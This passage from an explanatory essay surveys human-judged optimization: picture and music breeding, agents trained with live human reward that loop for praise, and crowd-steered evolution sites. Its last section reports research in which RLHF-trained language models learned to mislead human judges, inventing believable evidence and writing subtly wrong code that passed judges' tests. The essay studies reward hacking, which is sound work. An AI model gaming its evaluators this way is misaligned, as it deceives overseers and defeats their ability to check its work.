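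Those 20 numbers serve as the genes. The user selects pictures with traits they want, and the program mixes the numbers behind them and adds random changes. The user sets the size of these changes with a slider. The program also adds at least two new pictures to each generation, which restores some of the variety that a population of 20 loses. Because the generator was trained on photographs of faces, even random numbers usually produce something like a face, whereas programs that evolve mathematical expressions have to find face-like pictures by trial and error.

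The volunteers also bred images of shoes, with a picture from the generator as the target. Many found a close match within a few generations, and they rated their success at 3.8 out of 5. Their favourite shoe came on average 56 percent of the way through the run, compared with 79 percent for faces, because by then the shoes had become nearly identical. Bontrager and colleagues acknowledge that these results depend on the volunteers' opinions and aren't an objective measure of quality.

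The pictures also developed more visual flaws the longer people bred them. Bontrager and colleagues think the likely cause is that mixing and mutation produced lists of numbers unlike those the generator was trained on, so it worked less well. This resembles extremal Goodhart, except that the generator failed first and the judges could still see the flaws.

Image generators are much better than they were in 2018, so the poor picture quality is now mainly of historical interest. Users can breed pictures from newer generators in the same way, by varying the starting numbers or the written prompt. Fewer flaws would make breeding pictures more pleasant, but would also remove a visible warning that a search has gone too far.

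Fatigue provides less protection when the generator is good, because the 20-generation limit matters little if the first screen already contains polished, convincing pictures. This is purely a benefit when the aim is a beautiful picture, but when the picture has to be accurate, as with a composite of an offender, a witness may more readily accept a convincing face as the right one.

### Whether weak search prevents reward hacking

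Short searches protect judges from rare tricks and from their own faintest biases. They offer little protection from a common, obvious shortcut, because a feature that doubles a candidate's chance of selection usually spreads even in a population of ten. They also limit progress, so a short run may show no sign of hacking because selection changed very little.

The effect of fatigue depends on what kind of mistakes a tired judge makes. In this example, a judge again keeps the candidate they rate highest out of 16. The candidates' true value and an unrelated, easily seen cue each have a standard deviation of 1. A fresh judge gives the cue half as much weight as true value and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. One tired judge uses the same weights but has three times as much noise. Another has the same amount of noise as the fresh judge but gives true value half as much weight as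 the cue.

| Judge | True value of the winner | Amount of the cue in the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 1.44 | 0.72 |
| Tired and noisier | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Tired and relying on the cue | 0.72 | 1.44 |

Extra noise weakens selection for true value and the cue equally, so it makes the search slower without making it more misleading. A judge who relies on the cue makes the search both slower and more misleading. That judge's winner has half as much true value and twice as much of the cue as the fresh judge's winner.

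Fatigue can make selection harmful if the cue is negatively correlated with true value. With a correlation of −0.6 and everything else unchanged, the fresh judge's winner still has a true value of 1.30, but the winner chosen by the judge who relies on the cue falls to −0.19, slightly worse than a random pick. Selection would then improve the result early in a session and worsen it later. To an observer, this would look just like overoptimization, even though neither the candidates nor the selection pressure had changed.

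The figures are hypothetical, and they matter only if fatigue makes people rely more on easy cues. If it does, stopping when the judge tires is safer than continuing with an interface that makes judging feel effortless. Switching to a fresh judge would also help, but it would remove the limit on how long the search can run. The new judge would also lack the practice that apparently helped some of Briolat and colleagues' volunteers keep finding camouflaged targets.

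## Experiments with agents trained by a person's live reward

People who breed pictures judge each picture as a whole, but a person training an agent, a program that chooses its own actions, can reward or punish each action as it happens. Some agents learn to repeat whatever just earned approval. Others plan ahead to collect as much approval as possible over time, and these can exploit a trainer even when the trainer sees exactly what they are doing.

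### More reward than punishment

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. The trainers used a mouse to send her a green bar as a reward or a red bar as a punishment, and the size of the bar set the strength of the feedback. On average, 69.8 percent of the feedback was reward. Sophie's progress doesn't explain this, because 16 of the 18 trainers gave more rewards than punishments even in the first quarter of the session, when she was performing worst.

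Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found the same bias in records of 46 people who had trained agents to play the video game Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill. Forty-five of them gave more reward than punishment, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers, out of 27, whose agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game gave more reward than punishment. In Knox and Stone's own experiments, trainers pressed one key for reward, worth 1 point, and another for punishment, worth −1.

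Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people were trying to encourage Sophie, or that they gave up on punishment because she didn't seem to react to it. A robot's appearance may also affect how people reward it. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, showed 14 people recordings of a robot arm trying to pick up a soft toy and succeeding half the time. People gave an average of 2.65 rewards per punishment when the robot had a cute face and 1.71 when it had a plainer one, but with so few people the difference could be due to chance.

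### How praise can keep an agent from its goal

This judge bias matters when an agent adds up rewards over time, because the agent collects more reward the longer it takes. The bias would do little harm in a breeding program, where it raises every candidate's score alike.

How much this matters depends on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. If γ is the discount factor and r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards for successive steps, the agent tries to maximize

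r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor sets how much future rewards count, from 0, where only the next reward counts, to 1, where a reward in the distant future counts as much as one now.

Suppose someone is training a robot to walk to a door, and the session ends when it arrives. The trainer rewards steps that look promising and gives more reward than punishment overall. The room then probably contains a loop, such as a circle around a table, that earns the robot more reward than punishment. The robot can repeat the loop indefinitely, whereas reaching the door ends the rewards. With a discount factor of 1, enough laps earn more than any reward the trainer could give at the door, so the robot maximizes its reward by never reaching it. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem.

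A slightly lower discount factor doesn't solve it. If the loop earns an average of 0.5 points per step and the discount factor is 0.99, circling forever is worth

0.5 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50 points

Now suppose the door is ten steps away and the trainer gives 1 point for every step towards it. Walking to the door is worth only 9.6 points, although it earns twice as much per step as the loop. The trainer would have to add about 44 points for the last step to make arriving the better choice. With a discount factor of 0.7, the loop is worth 1.7 points, so 2 points for the last step would be enough.

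*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) explains that an agent rewarded by another program may also loop instead of finishing its task if no step earns a negative reward. This familiar design error is easy to make by accident with human trainers because they reward generously.

### Agents that circled instead of finishing

Knox and Stone first tested the idea on the car, which has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. They fitted a separate reward model to each of 19 trainers' records, then trained new agents on each model with discount factors from 0 to 1. Each agent had 4,000 attempts of up to 400 steps.

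With a discount factor of 1, the agents trained on all 19 models ended up using all 400 steps without reaching the top, the worst possible performance. With 0.99, the same happened for 18 of the 19. Yet for every trainer, the agent with a discount factor of 1 collected more predicted reward than the one with 0. All five of the failing agents that the researchers watched were going in circles. The agents had performed well at first and then quickly collapsed, which is the pattern of overoptimization.

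The original trainers had taught agents that considered only the next reward, and they might have responded differently to agents that planned ahead. They also weren't present to discourage the new agents from circling. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment in which 42 people trained agents live. The agent had to navigate a grid of 30 cells, where the shortest route took 19 steps. Each person trained an agent with one of five discount factors until it had reached the goal five times or taken 300 steps.

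Success again fell as the discount factor rose. The difference between factors of 0 and 0.9 was statistically significant, and the difference between 0 and 1 was much clearer. At every discount factor, the agents that never reached the goal had received more reward relative to punishment than all the others.

Trainers did become harsher when the discount factor was high. Every trainer whose agent had a discount factor of 0 gave more reward than punishment, but most of those whose agents had a factor of 0.99 or 1 gave more punishment. One trainer reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. This may not have been deliberate, since an agent that wanders gives its trainer more to punish. The punishment also wasn't enough to remove every loop with net reward. At the end of training, 35 of the 42 reward models still contained one, including half of those from trainers who had mostly punished.

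### Whether the reward model was at fault

All these agents acted on a model's prediction of the trainer's reward, so errors in the model could in principle have caused the loops. That is unlikely in the grid experiment, because the model had a separate component for each cell and generalized only slightly to neighbouring cells. This limited how much reward it could predict where the trainer had given none. The model also kept learning during the session and lowered its prediction after a step that earned no response, so a trainer could have removed a loop's value by ignoring the agent. If the trainer kept praising the agent, even a perfect model of the trainer's reward would have led to the same loop.

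In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) looked for loops in people's responses without fitting a model to them. They asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to walk along a garden path to a house without stepping on the flower beds. Each person saw 24 dogs make one move each, covering every possible move in the nine-square garden, and responded to each move on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1).

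The researchers then added up each person's responses to a six-step loop. The dog walks three steps along the path, turns off through the flower beds and returns to the start. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 people, and the average was 1.20 points per lap. Most people had also said that a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing, so they understood that rewards could make up for punishments.

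*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the 39 people used reward and punishment about equally overall. A loop can therefore earn net praise even when the trainer isn't generous. Four of the loop's six steps are correct, counting the step out of the flower beds, and two are wrong, so a trainer who gives 1 point for each correct step and −1 for each wrong one awards 2 points per lap.

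The same paper describes a test of live reward with no reward model. Some of its simulated pupils used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates each action's long-term value and updates the estimate directly from the person's latest response. These pupils learned to stay on the path, but people generally couldn't teach them to complete the task by entering the house, so reward hacking still occurred without a reward model.

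### Praise as communication

The trainers in these experiments could see the dog pacing outside the house, whereas the people watching OpenAI's simulated robot hand were fooled by a false appearance. Most of the trainers' individual responses were sensible, such as praising a correct step along the path. The problem arose because the program treated praise as a reward to accumulate.

Ho and colleagues distinguish two uses of reward. A trainer can use it as an incentive, which works only if the desired behaviour earns the most reward overall, or as a signal that an action was right or wrong, expecting the learner to work out the rest. Of the 39 people who trained the dogs, 15 mostly rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded almost any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, so a dog could earn rewards by walking back and forth. In the 2015 analysis, only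 one person's responses suited a learner that maximizes reward.

Thomaz and colleagues had also seen signs that trainers used rewards to communicate. Fifteen of their 18 trainers rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf, apparently to suggest that Sophie use it next. The learning program treated this as a reward for what she had already done.

People might stop praising each step once the learner knows the task, which would remove the reward for looping. To test this, Ho and colleagues had people train a single dog that was programmed to improve regardless of what they did. After two days of perfect performance, 24 of 37 people still gave the six-step loop a positive total. In a longer version with seven perfect days, the average total fell to 0.19 points, too little to distinguish from zero, although people still praised the individual correct steps. Praise fades with success,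 but a learner that has already found a loop with a positive total may never perform the task well enough for that to happen.

In the final three experiments, each with 180 people, the pupils actually learned from the responses. Some tried to maximize reward, while others treated each response as evidence about which behaviour the trainer wanted. Training lasted ten simulated days of at most ten steps each. People easily taught the pupils that treated responses as evidence but struggled to teach the reward-maximizing ones, whether the pupil was a dog or a small child. Reward-maximizing pupils could learn the task from a simulated trainer that rewarded only arrival at the house.

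People did not reduce their praise for the steps that these pupils were exploiting. In two of the three experiments, some reward-maximizing pupils received slightly more praise than the others. Pupils that planned ahead using a map of the garden were better at maximizing reward than those that learned by trial and error, which generally made them harder to teach and worse at the task. Sessions lasted at most 100 steps, so people had little time to discover what was going wrong. They might have learned to respond differently in a longer session.

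### Removing praise or looking less far ahead

Making every response negative eliminates profitable loops, since the agent then does best by finishing quickly, but Knox and Stone reject this approach because it works only if every possible ending is good. If the room contains a pit, an agent that only ever receives punishment may jump in to end the session. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) adds that leaving out praise limits what trainers can express, since they use praise and punishment in different ways.

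Eggers and colleagues built a program that randomly turns some rewards into punishments when a trainer rewards too many poor actions. This improved performance in a small simulated test. But the program needs a score from the task itself to recognise poor actions, and developers who rely on human judgement usually don't have one.

For practical use, Knox and Stone recommend making the agent short-sighted. With a discount factor of 0, it takes whichever action should earn the most reward immediately, so the prospect of a long series of small rewards doesn't keep it from reaching the goal. Nearly all earlier researchers had used discount factors of 0.9 or less, which may be why the problem hadn't attracted attention. One group used 0.99, but its time steps lasted five milliseconds, so a reward one second ahead counted for only 13 percent of its value.

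The trainer has to guide a short-sighted agent through every part of the task, and the agent learns a route but not the goal. Knox and Stone (2014) showed this in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* by blocking the path after training. Among agents that had learned the task, 9 of the 19 with a discount factor of 0.99 found another way to the goal, compared with 1 of the 14 with a factor of 0.9 and none with lower factors.

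### Letting the rewards continue

Those far-sighted agents had learned the task because Knox and Stone changed what happened at the goal. Reaching it sent the agent back to the start, where it could keep earning rewards, instead of ending the session. In a task that never ends, adding the same amount to every reward also leaves the best behaviour unchanged, so a trainer who is generous with every reward does no harm.

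Knox and Stone repeated the grid experiment in this form with 107 people. Success no longer fell as the discount factor rose towards 0.99, and agents with a factor of 0.99 had the highest rate of full success. They describe this as the first consistent success in training a far-sighted agent with live human reward.

The change should also help with some loops that don't depend on generosity. In the dog task, a trainer who gives 1 point for each correct move and −1 for each wrong one awards 2 points for the six-step loop, or a third of a point per step. The direct route to the house earns 4 points in four steps. If the dog returned to the start, repeating the direct route would earn three times as much per step as the loop. But if the trainer rewards every step onto the path equally, pacing back and forth would earn as much per step as going to the house.

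A more serious limitation is that the agents in the successful experiment could recalculate the value of all 30 cells about 40 times per step. Large tasks have too many situations for that, so agents usually concentrate on those they can reach soon. When Knox and Stone tested such an agent, it took an average of 272 steps to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 93 for the original agent. They suspect that praise made familiar cells look better than unexplored ones, which still had a value of zero. The agent therefore stayed near the cells it knew, and the trainer could not reward it for approaching the goal.

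Another experiment added a pit closer to the start than the goal was. When sessions ended at the pit or the goal, the agent that planned less thoroughly succeeded significantly more often than the one that planned well, perhaps because it was worse at finding loops that yielded net positive reward.

### Treating feedback as advice

The alternative is to change how the agent interprets praise. Ho and colleagues' successful agents began with a list of possible behaviours (2,592 in one version), each specifying one move for every square. A reward made the behaviours that included the rewarded move more probable, and a punishment made those that included the punished move less probable. The agent then chose the move most likely to be correct. It gained nothing from receiving the same praise twice, so it had no incentive to circle back for more.

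An agent trained this way depends on its trainer's knowledge, because it copies approved moves and so learns only what the trainer already believes is right. A far-sighted agent that understands the goal might find a better route than the trainer had in mind. Listing every behaviour also becomes impractical in larger tasks. A grid of 30 cells with four moves in each has about 10¹⁸ possible behaviours, so an agent would need some way to narrow them down.

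People's feedback on an action can depend on how the agent behaved before. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, had people train a virtual dog that had previously behaved badly, fairly well or perfectly. In the last round, every dog took the same first step, on a safe but indirect route. On a scale from −50 to 50, people gave that step an average of 9.8 if the dog had behaved badly, −18.3 if it had behaved fairly well and −10.8 if it had behaved perfectly. They were judging whether the dog had improved, as well as whether the step was right. An agent that maximized this feedback might gain by behaving badly and then improving again.

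MacGlashan and colleagues designed a method called COACH for this kind of feedback. It treats a trainer's response as a judgement of how much better or worse an action was than the agent's usual behaviour, and makes better actions more likely and worse ones less likely. An earlier method treated each response as a fixed rating, so agents could forget what they had learned when praise faded as they improved. COACH avoids this problem, and the team used it to teach a real robot five behaviours. If the trainer's responses accurately reflect improvement, COACH is mathematically guaranteed to reach a behaviour that no small change can improve, but a very different behaviour might still be better.

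More recent work also turns ratings into relative judgements. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) describes real-time ratings as noisy and inconsistent, so it compares an agent's actions within short periods and discards unclear cases. These comparisons train a reward model that continues to guide the agent after the person has left. This saves the person's time but brings back the reward model's errors.

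## Observations from public websites where crowds steer evolution

When a trainer stops, another person can take over instead of a reward model. Public websites have run evolutionary searches this way since the early 2000s, with hundreds or thousands of people each making a few choices. One person usually tires after 10 or 20 generations, but a crowd can continue for much longer. Longer searches lose the protection that short ones have against rare tricks and faint biases, so these sites can show what happens when live human selection runs for a very long time.

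### Pooling votes or passing pictures on

The obvious way to share the work is to let everyone vote on the same population. *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) describes several such projects. Electric Sheep is a screen saver that sends users fractal animations, called sheep, and lets them vote for the ones they like. The Living Image Project displayed coloured pictures on a web page and bred a new generation after every 300 votes. After 14 months and 8,346 votes, it had completed only 25 generations. The voters also had no way to agree on a direction, so one person's choices could cancel another's.

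Secretan and colleagues opened Picbreeder to the public in August 2007. Each user works alone, selecting the pictures they like from a set of 15 and breeding 15 more from them. When they are satisfied, they publish a picture. Anyone else can then start a new run from it, which is called branching, while the original stays on the site. Breeding one landscape from a random start took 40 generations, but turning a published landscape into a different one took only 14, because the shoreline and skyline were already in place.

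Each picture comes from a network of simple mathematical functions, called a compositional pattern-producing network. The network calculates each pixel's colour from its horizontal position, vertical position and distance from the centre. A bell-shaped function can make the picture symmetrical, and a sine wave can make parts of it repeat. The networks start small, and mutation adds functions and connections over the generations, so a picture with a long ancestry can have more detail than one bred from scratch.

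### Longer lineages, similar ratings

By August 2010, Picbreeder had more than 7,500 published pictures and just over 500 registered users, and 88 percent of the pictures branched from an earlier one. The median picture took its publisher 11 generations to evolve, but its full ancestry spanned 135 generations. If users had picked one picture out of 15 in every generation, 135 choices would provide up to 527 bits of selection, compared with about 80 bits for one person's run of 20 generations.

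Users could also rate published pictures. Secretan and colleagues counted 763 as top-rated, meaning that at least three people had rated them and their average rating was 3.0 or higher. Only 2 percent of these had taken 20 generations or fewer to evolve, which the researchers count in favour of branching. But nearly all pictures on the site had long ancestries. The top-rated ones had taken an average of 154 generations, compared with 151 for all published pictures.

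Among rated pictures, the correlation between the number of generations and the average rating was 0.088, so the number of generations accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in ratings. This gives no evidence of overoptimization or that hundreds of extra choices made pictures more popular. A correlation near zero could also occur if ratings rose and then fell over the generations. The data are also sparse, with an average of only 1.37 ratings per picture.

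Top-rated pictures had more top-rated offspring, averaging 0.37 compared with 0.09 for all pictures. Secretan and colleagues take this as a reason to promote promising designs. However, top-rated pictures also had about four times as many users branch from them (1.09 compared with 0.27). Both groups had about one top-rated offspring for every three users who branched, so the popular pictures may have had more successful offspring because more people branched from them. The site encouraged this by putting top-rated pictures on its front page, but it also showed eight random pictures there, which gave less popular ones a chance.

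Picbreeder's records mainly reflect the tastes of a few enthusiasts. Most visitors only looked at pictures, while ten people published more than half of the top-rated ones. One person published over 2,500 pictures, about a third of the collection.

The ten labels those people most often gave the pictures they bred were "Face", "Eye", "Alien", "Creature", "Fish", "Bird", "Cool Pattern", "Dog", "Animal" and "Ghost". The encoding makes symmetry easy, which helps with faces and animals, but human choice was evidently needed to produce them. Secretan and colleagues also bred pictures for similar numbers of generations by choosing parents at random, and the examples they give don't resemble anything recognisable.

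### Breeding the same pictures on purpose

Picbreeder users can find a skull or a butterfly without looking for one. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) tested whether a program could find such pictures when given them as targets. They tried to evolve six Picbreeder pictures again with the same encoding and the same method of adding complexity, but replaced the users with a formula. The formula scored each candidate by how closely its brightness matched the target's at every pixel and how closely the changes between neighbouring pixels matched.

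Each picture had 20 attempts of up to 30,000 generations, with 150 candidates per generation. An attempt succeeded if its score passed a threshold at which the copy looked reasonable.

| Target picture | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful attempts, of 20 | Average generations in successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
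| Warp | 5 | 0 | none |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | none |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | none |

The users who bred the Skull saw about 1,100 pictures along its line of descent, while each failed attempt to copy it went through 4.5 million.

Woolley and Stanley blame the use of a target. The Skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Users kept those pictures because they liked them, but a formula that rewards resemblance to a skull would reject them. The researchers call such ancestors stepping stones and argue that a more accurate measure of resemblance would do worse, because it would reject them more reliably.

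This explanation doesn't cover every failure. The Simple picture came from the first, random generation, so it had no stepping stones to miss, yet six attempts failed to reproduce it. When Woolley and Stanley supplied the right network and let the search adjust only its five connection strengths, 19 of 20 attempts succeeded, so the difficulty was in building the network. A search rewarded for each small improvement tends to add a piece to the network each time. Even the successful copies of the Simple picture and the Crescent had about 20 functions, while the originals had six or seven.

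The comparison is also uneven. Picbreeder's users could have found any of a huge number of interesting pictures, whereas the program had to find one particular picture that people had already found. Woolley and Stanley say that a person trying to breed the Skull from scratch would find it virtually impossible. The experiment is good evidence that a fixed target can be very hard to reach by rewarding resemblance to it, but weaker evidence that people search better than formulas.

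### Choosing without a fixed score

The result suggests that human selection might escape overoptimization when there is no fixed score to optimize too far. Picbreeder's users don't select by one measure throughout. Someone breeding faces may notice a shape like a car and follow that instead, and the next person to branch from the picture may want something else.

Woolley and Stanley did not make this argument about reward hacking, and their experiment doesn't test it. Their formula measured what they wanted, which was resemblance to the target, and the search mostly failed to achieve a high score. The closest result to reward hacking was the successful copies, which looked right but had bloated networks. Woolley and Stanley expect such networks to be a poor basis for further evolution, which the score didn't measure.

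Users' changing goals don't remove a bias that they all share. If nearly all users slightly prefer pictures with eyes, each new user adds to the effect of the last, whatever else they are looking for.

Without a fixed goal, success is also hard to check. Woolley and Stanley answer the anticipated complaint that Picbreeder found the Skull only once by saying that the site's real achievement is to keep producing interesting pictures, such as a car, a dolphin, an apple and a penguin. That is a reasonable way to judge a site for breeding pictures, since users want interesting pictures and know when a picture interests them. But if the users' interest is both the guide for the search and the measure of its success, no result could show that it was a poor guide.

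Researchers can let people follow their interests and still test the result separately. In *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (Woolley and Stanley, 2013), the candidates were neural networks that steered a simulated robot through mazes with dead ends close to the goal. These dead ends trap a search that rewards robots for getting nearer to the goal. Novelty search avoids this by rewarding robots for ending up somewhere new, whether or not it is closer to the goal.

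Woolley and Stanley added a person to novelty search to pick out promising behaviours. The person could breed from them in the usual way, run a short novelty search from them, or have the program optimize them for reaching the goal. This found solutions three to four times faster than novelty search alone, and eight to ten times faster in clock time, including the time the person took to choose.

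Success in the maze doesn't depend on taste, because a robot either gets through or it doesn't. The result supports the idea that people can recognise useful steps that a simple score would reject. But a robot's path through a maze is easy to see, which leaves little room to fool the person watching. The people steering evolution could also use a formula for the final approach, so the experiment doesn't isolate the value of human choice.

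### Music from listeners' ratings

DarwinTunes, a website where the public rated short loops of computer-generated sound, was the largest of these experiments with a single shared population. *Evolution of music by public choice* (MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues, 2012) reports that 6,931 people took part and that the population evolved for 2,513 generations. Inside Science's *Evolution Produces Tasteful Tunes* (2012) reports 85,533 ratings, or about 12 per person, so it is unlikely that many listeners grew tired.

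The loops lasted eight seconds and began as more or less random sounds. MacCallum and colleagues built them from pure electronic tones because some listeners might dislike a particular instrument, but they fixed the beat and used the standard Western scale. People rated each loop on a five-point scale from "I can't stand it" to "I love it". Whenever 20 of the 100 loops had ratings, the program removed the ten rated lowest and paired the other ten to produce offspring. It then removed the parents too, so each generation replaced a fifth of the population.

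Ratings collected during the run couldn't reliably show whether the music was improving, since listeners may have become more demanding as the loops got better. So at the end, the researchers had people rate loops from different generations side by side. Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music* reports that average appeal rose quickly for about 600 generations and then levelled off. Because these were new ratings, lucky scores during the run could not have produced the rise.

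The loops' chords also became clearer and their rhythms more complex, as measured by computer. Both features were associated with higher ratings, and both levelled off at about the same time as the loops' appeal.

The plateau might mean that the loops had become as pleasing as such loops can be, or that listeners could no longer tell better from worse. MacCallum and colleagues found a different cause with the Price equation, which splits evolutionary change into two parts:

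change in the average = effect of selection + effect of imperfect inheritance

MacCallum and colleagues concluded that the plateau arose mostly because mixing and mutation undid the gains from listeners' choices. Suppose the loops in one generation have an average appeal of 3.0, and the ones listeners choose as parents average 3.3. If mixing and mutation then lower the offspring's appeal by 0.3 on average, the next generation is back at 3.0, even though listeners chose well. The researchers also estimated which combination of chords and rhythm people would like best and found that the loops had not reached it. Good loops may have depended on combinations of genes that mixing broke up, or on delicate structures that mutation easily damaged.

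DarwinTunes therefore ran for thousands of generations without the fall in quality expected from overoptimization, though it measured only appeal. The run is also a weaker test than its length suggests, because the music hardly improved for about three-quarters of it, and the damage that kept good loops from getting better would also have broken up any finely tuned trick for winning votes.

The listeners who made the final comparisons came from the same website as those who steered the evolution. The biologist Armand Leroi, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the music sounded like electronic dance music and that he wouldn't be surprised if ravers had shaped it. If they did, a final panel of ravers would have approved of music that folk singers might not have liked.

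Sharon Levy, who teaches music literature at the Juilliard School, told Inside Science that much of the most important Western music depends on how composers develop their material over long stretches. Listeners who rate eight-second loops cannot select for such development. MacCallum claimed only that the loops had become more pleasing to Western listeners, which he said was "not the same as a Mahler symphony".

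### Which features popular choice spreads

Features can also spread for reasons other than popularity. Some are easy for the program to produce, and others take over by luck in a small population. The best way to separate these effects from human preference is to run the same program without the humans.

Sidorov, Hawkins and colleagues (2014), in *µTunes*, evolved a population of 100 simple melodies through a website. Visitors heard two at a time and chose the one they preferred, and the top fifth of the population bred. About 7,000 choices produced 45 generations. The researchers then started again from the same melodies and replaced every choice with a coin toss.

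Compared with the coin-toss population, the melodies that people chose became simpler and more repetitive, rose and fell less often, and used more of the intervals that Western listeners find harmonious. Their rhythms became more varied, but so did those in the coin-toss population, because the program cut notes into shorter ones when it spliced melodies together. Without the comparison, Sidorov and colleagues would have overestimated how much of this change came from listeners.

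Each condition had only one population, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Sidorov and colleagues also conclude that the mix of intervals came out more like Western classical music than English folk music, but this looks doubtful because the correlations they give, 0.053 and 0.050, are both close to zero.

In *Effect of psychological bias separates cultural from biological evolution*, a reply to the DarwinTunes study, Claidière, Kirby and Sperber (2012) argue that similar patterns can arise without selection. In experiments by Kirby and others, people learned an artificial language and passed on their version to the next learner. Nobody chose between versions, but the languages gradually acquired basic properties of real ones because people's learning errors all tended in the same direction. This can't explain the DarwinTunes results, because a computer copied the music and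 changed it at random. But it does limit what we can infer from DarwinTunes about real music, which people remember, copy imperfectly and deliberately alter.

With a good comparison, records like these can show which features spread because people liked them, but not that the results are better in any other way, because nobody measured anything else. That doesn't matter for a tune meant only to please the people who vote. But if the site had asked for a tune to help people fall asleep, researchers would have had to time how long listeners took to fall asleep, and the most popular lullaby might not have been the most effective.

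### Paying strangers to choose

People volunteer to breed pictures and music because they enjoy it, but few would volunteer for a dull task. In *Boosting Interactive Evolution using Human Computation Markets*, Lehman and Miikkulainen instead paid for judgements on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for money. A worker rated nine pictures from one to five and received five cents. Five workers judged each generation, so a run of ten generations cost $2.50. At that price, the 2,300 tasks in all the experiments cost about $115.

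Of the 620 judges in the picture experiments, 419 did only one task, which was a single screen. These 419 couldn't get tired, follow an idea from one generation to the next or learn to recognise a recurring trick.

Lehman and Miikkulainen then paid for ten new ratings of each run's favourite pictures from the first and last generations, shown in random order. Selection had worked best when the first generation was already interesting. For these runs, a program had prepared the starting pictures by searching for rare combinations of features such as symmetry. The final favourites from these runs were rated significantly higher than the initial ones, and higher than the final favourites from runs that started with random pictures.

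In a duller task, workers judged arrangements of the same four images on a page. Every initial arrangement had the images bunched in the top left corner, and after ten generations the images had spread out to fill the space. New ratings again confirmed a significant improvement, but the researchers had deliberately made the starting point poor.

These checks are stronger than Picbreeder's ratings because every picture got the same number of judgements and none benefited from front-page placement. But the new raters came from the same marketplace and answered the same question about visual appeal, so they would have shared any bias common among the original raters.

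Lehman and Miikkulainen also had to decide how to combine the five workers' ratings, and in early trials averaging them gave worse results. Interesting pictures tended to divide people, while mediocre ones got lukewarm ratings from nearly everyone. Suppose one picture gets ratings of 5, 5, 1, 1 and 1, and another gets 3 from all five workers. The second has the higher average, 3.0 to 2.6, and would always win. Lehman and Miikkulainen instead gave each picture offspring in proportion to the number of workers who had rated it highest. Under that rule, the first picture gets two-fifths of the offspring, and its line survives. Which pictures evolved therefore depended on the rule for combining opinions, which the workers had not chosen, as well as on the opinions themselves.

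## Experiments on whether people approve of correct answers

People who breed tunes and pictures judge them by taste, but an answer to a factual question is right or wrong whatever its reader thinks. Researchers can therefore ask people to judge a language model's answers and compare their verdicts with an answer key. If training makes people accept more answers without making more answers correct, the extra approval comes from the judges' mistakes.

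### More convincing but no more correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) made this comparison for reading and programming in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training with a reward model. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide whether the model was right, and could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program, and could run it and write tests for it.

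The answer key for the reading task came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. Each programming problem came with 34 tests on average, and a program was correct if it passed all of them.

These judges took no part in the training. For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models, one fitted to people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to fit a reward model. People in a pilot study had judged each program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This reward correlated with the human verdicts at 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between different people's verdicts. Actual correctness correlated with the human verdicts at only 0.49.

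| Task and training signal | Rise in approval (points) | Judges' error rate, before and after training (%) | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialized reward model | 6.0 | 42.9, 58.5 | 41.0, 65.1 |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8, 48.2 | 46.7, 70.2 |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3, 45.7 | 29.6, 47.9 |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the questions can't explain the rise. A few gullible judges can't explain it either, because between 71 and 90 percent of the judges made more errors after training. The judges also tried just as hard, using the full three minutes for reading and slightly more time than before on the programs.

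Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. Its wrong programs became harder to read, and they often passed every test the judge wrote. One passed 27 percent of the full set of tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58 percent, but its mistake was easy to find.

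The error rates give a rough idea of what these judges would have rewarded if they had steered the training. Suppose half of the answers are right, as they would be if the model guessed. The approval rate for right answers then exceeds the rate for wrong ones by

1 − 2 × error rate

Before training with the specialized reward model, right answers would have had a 14-percentage-point advantage, so selection by these judges would have improved accuracy. After training, wrong answers would have had a 17-point advantage, so selection would have favoured mistakes. With the general reward model, right answers' advantage would have shrunk from 18 points to 4. The judges and the time limit stayed the same, so the change came from the answers.

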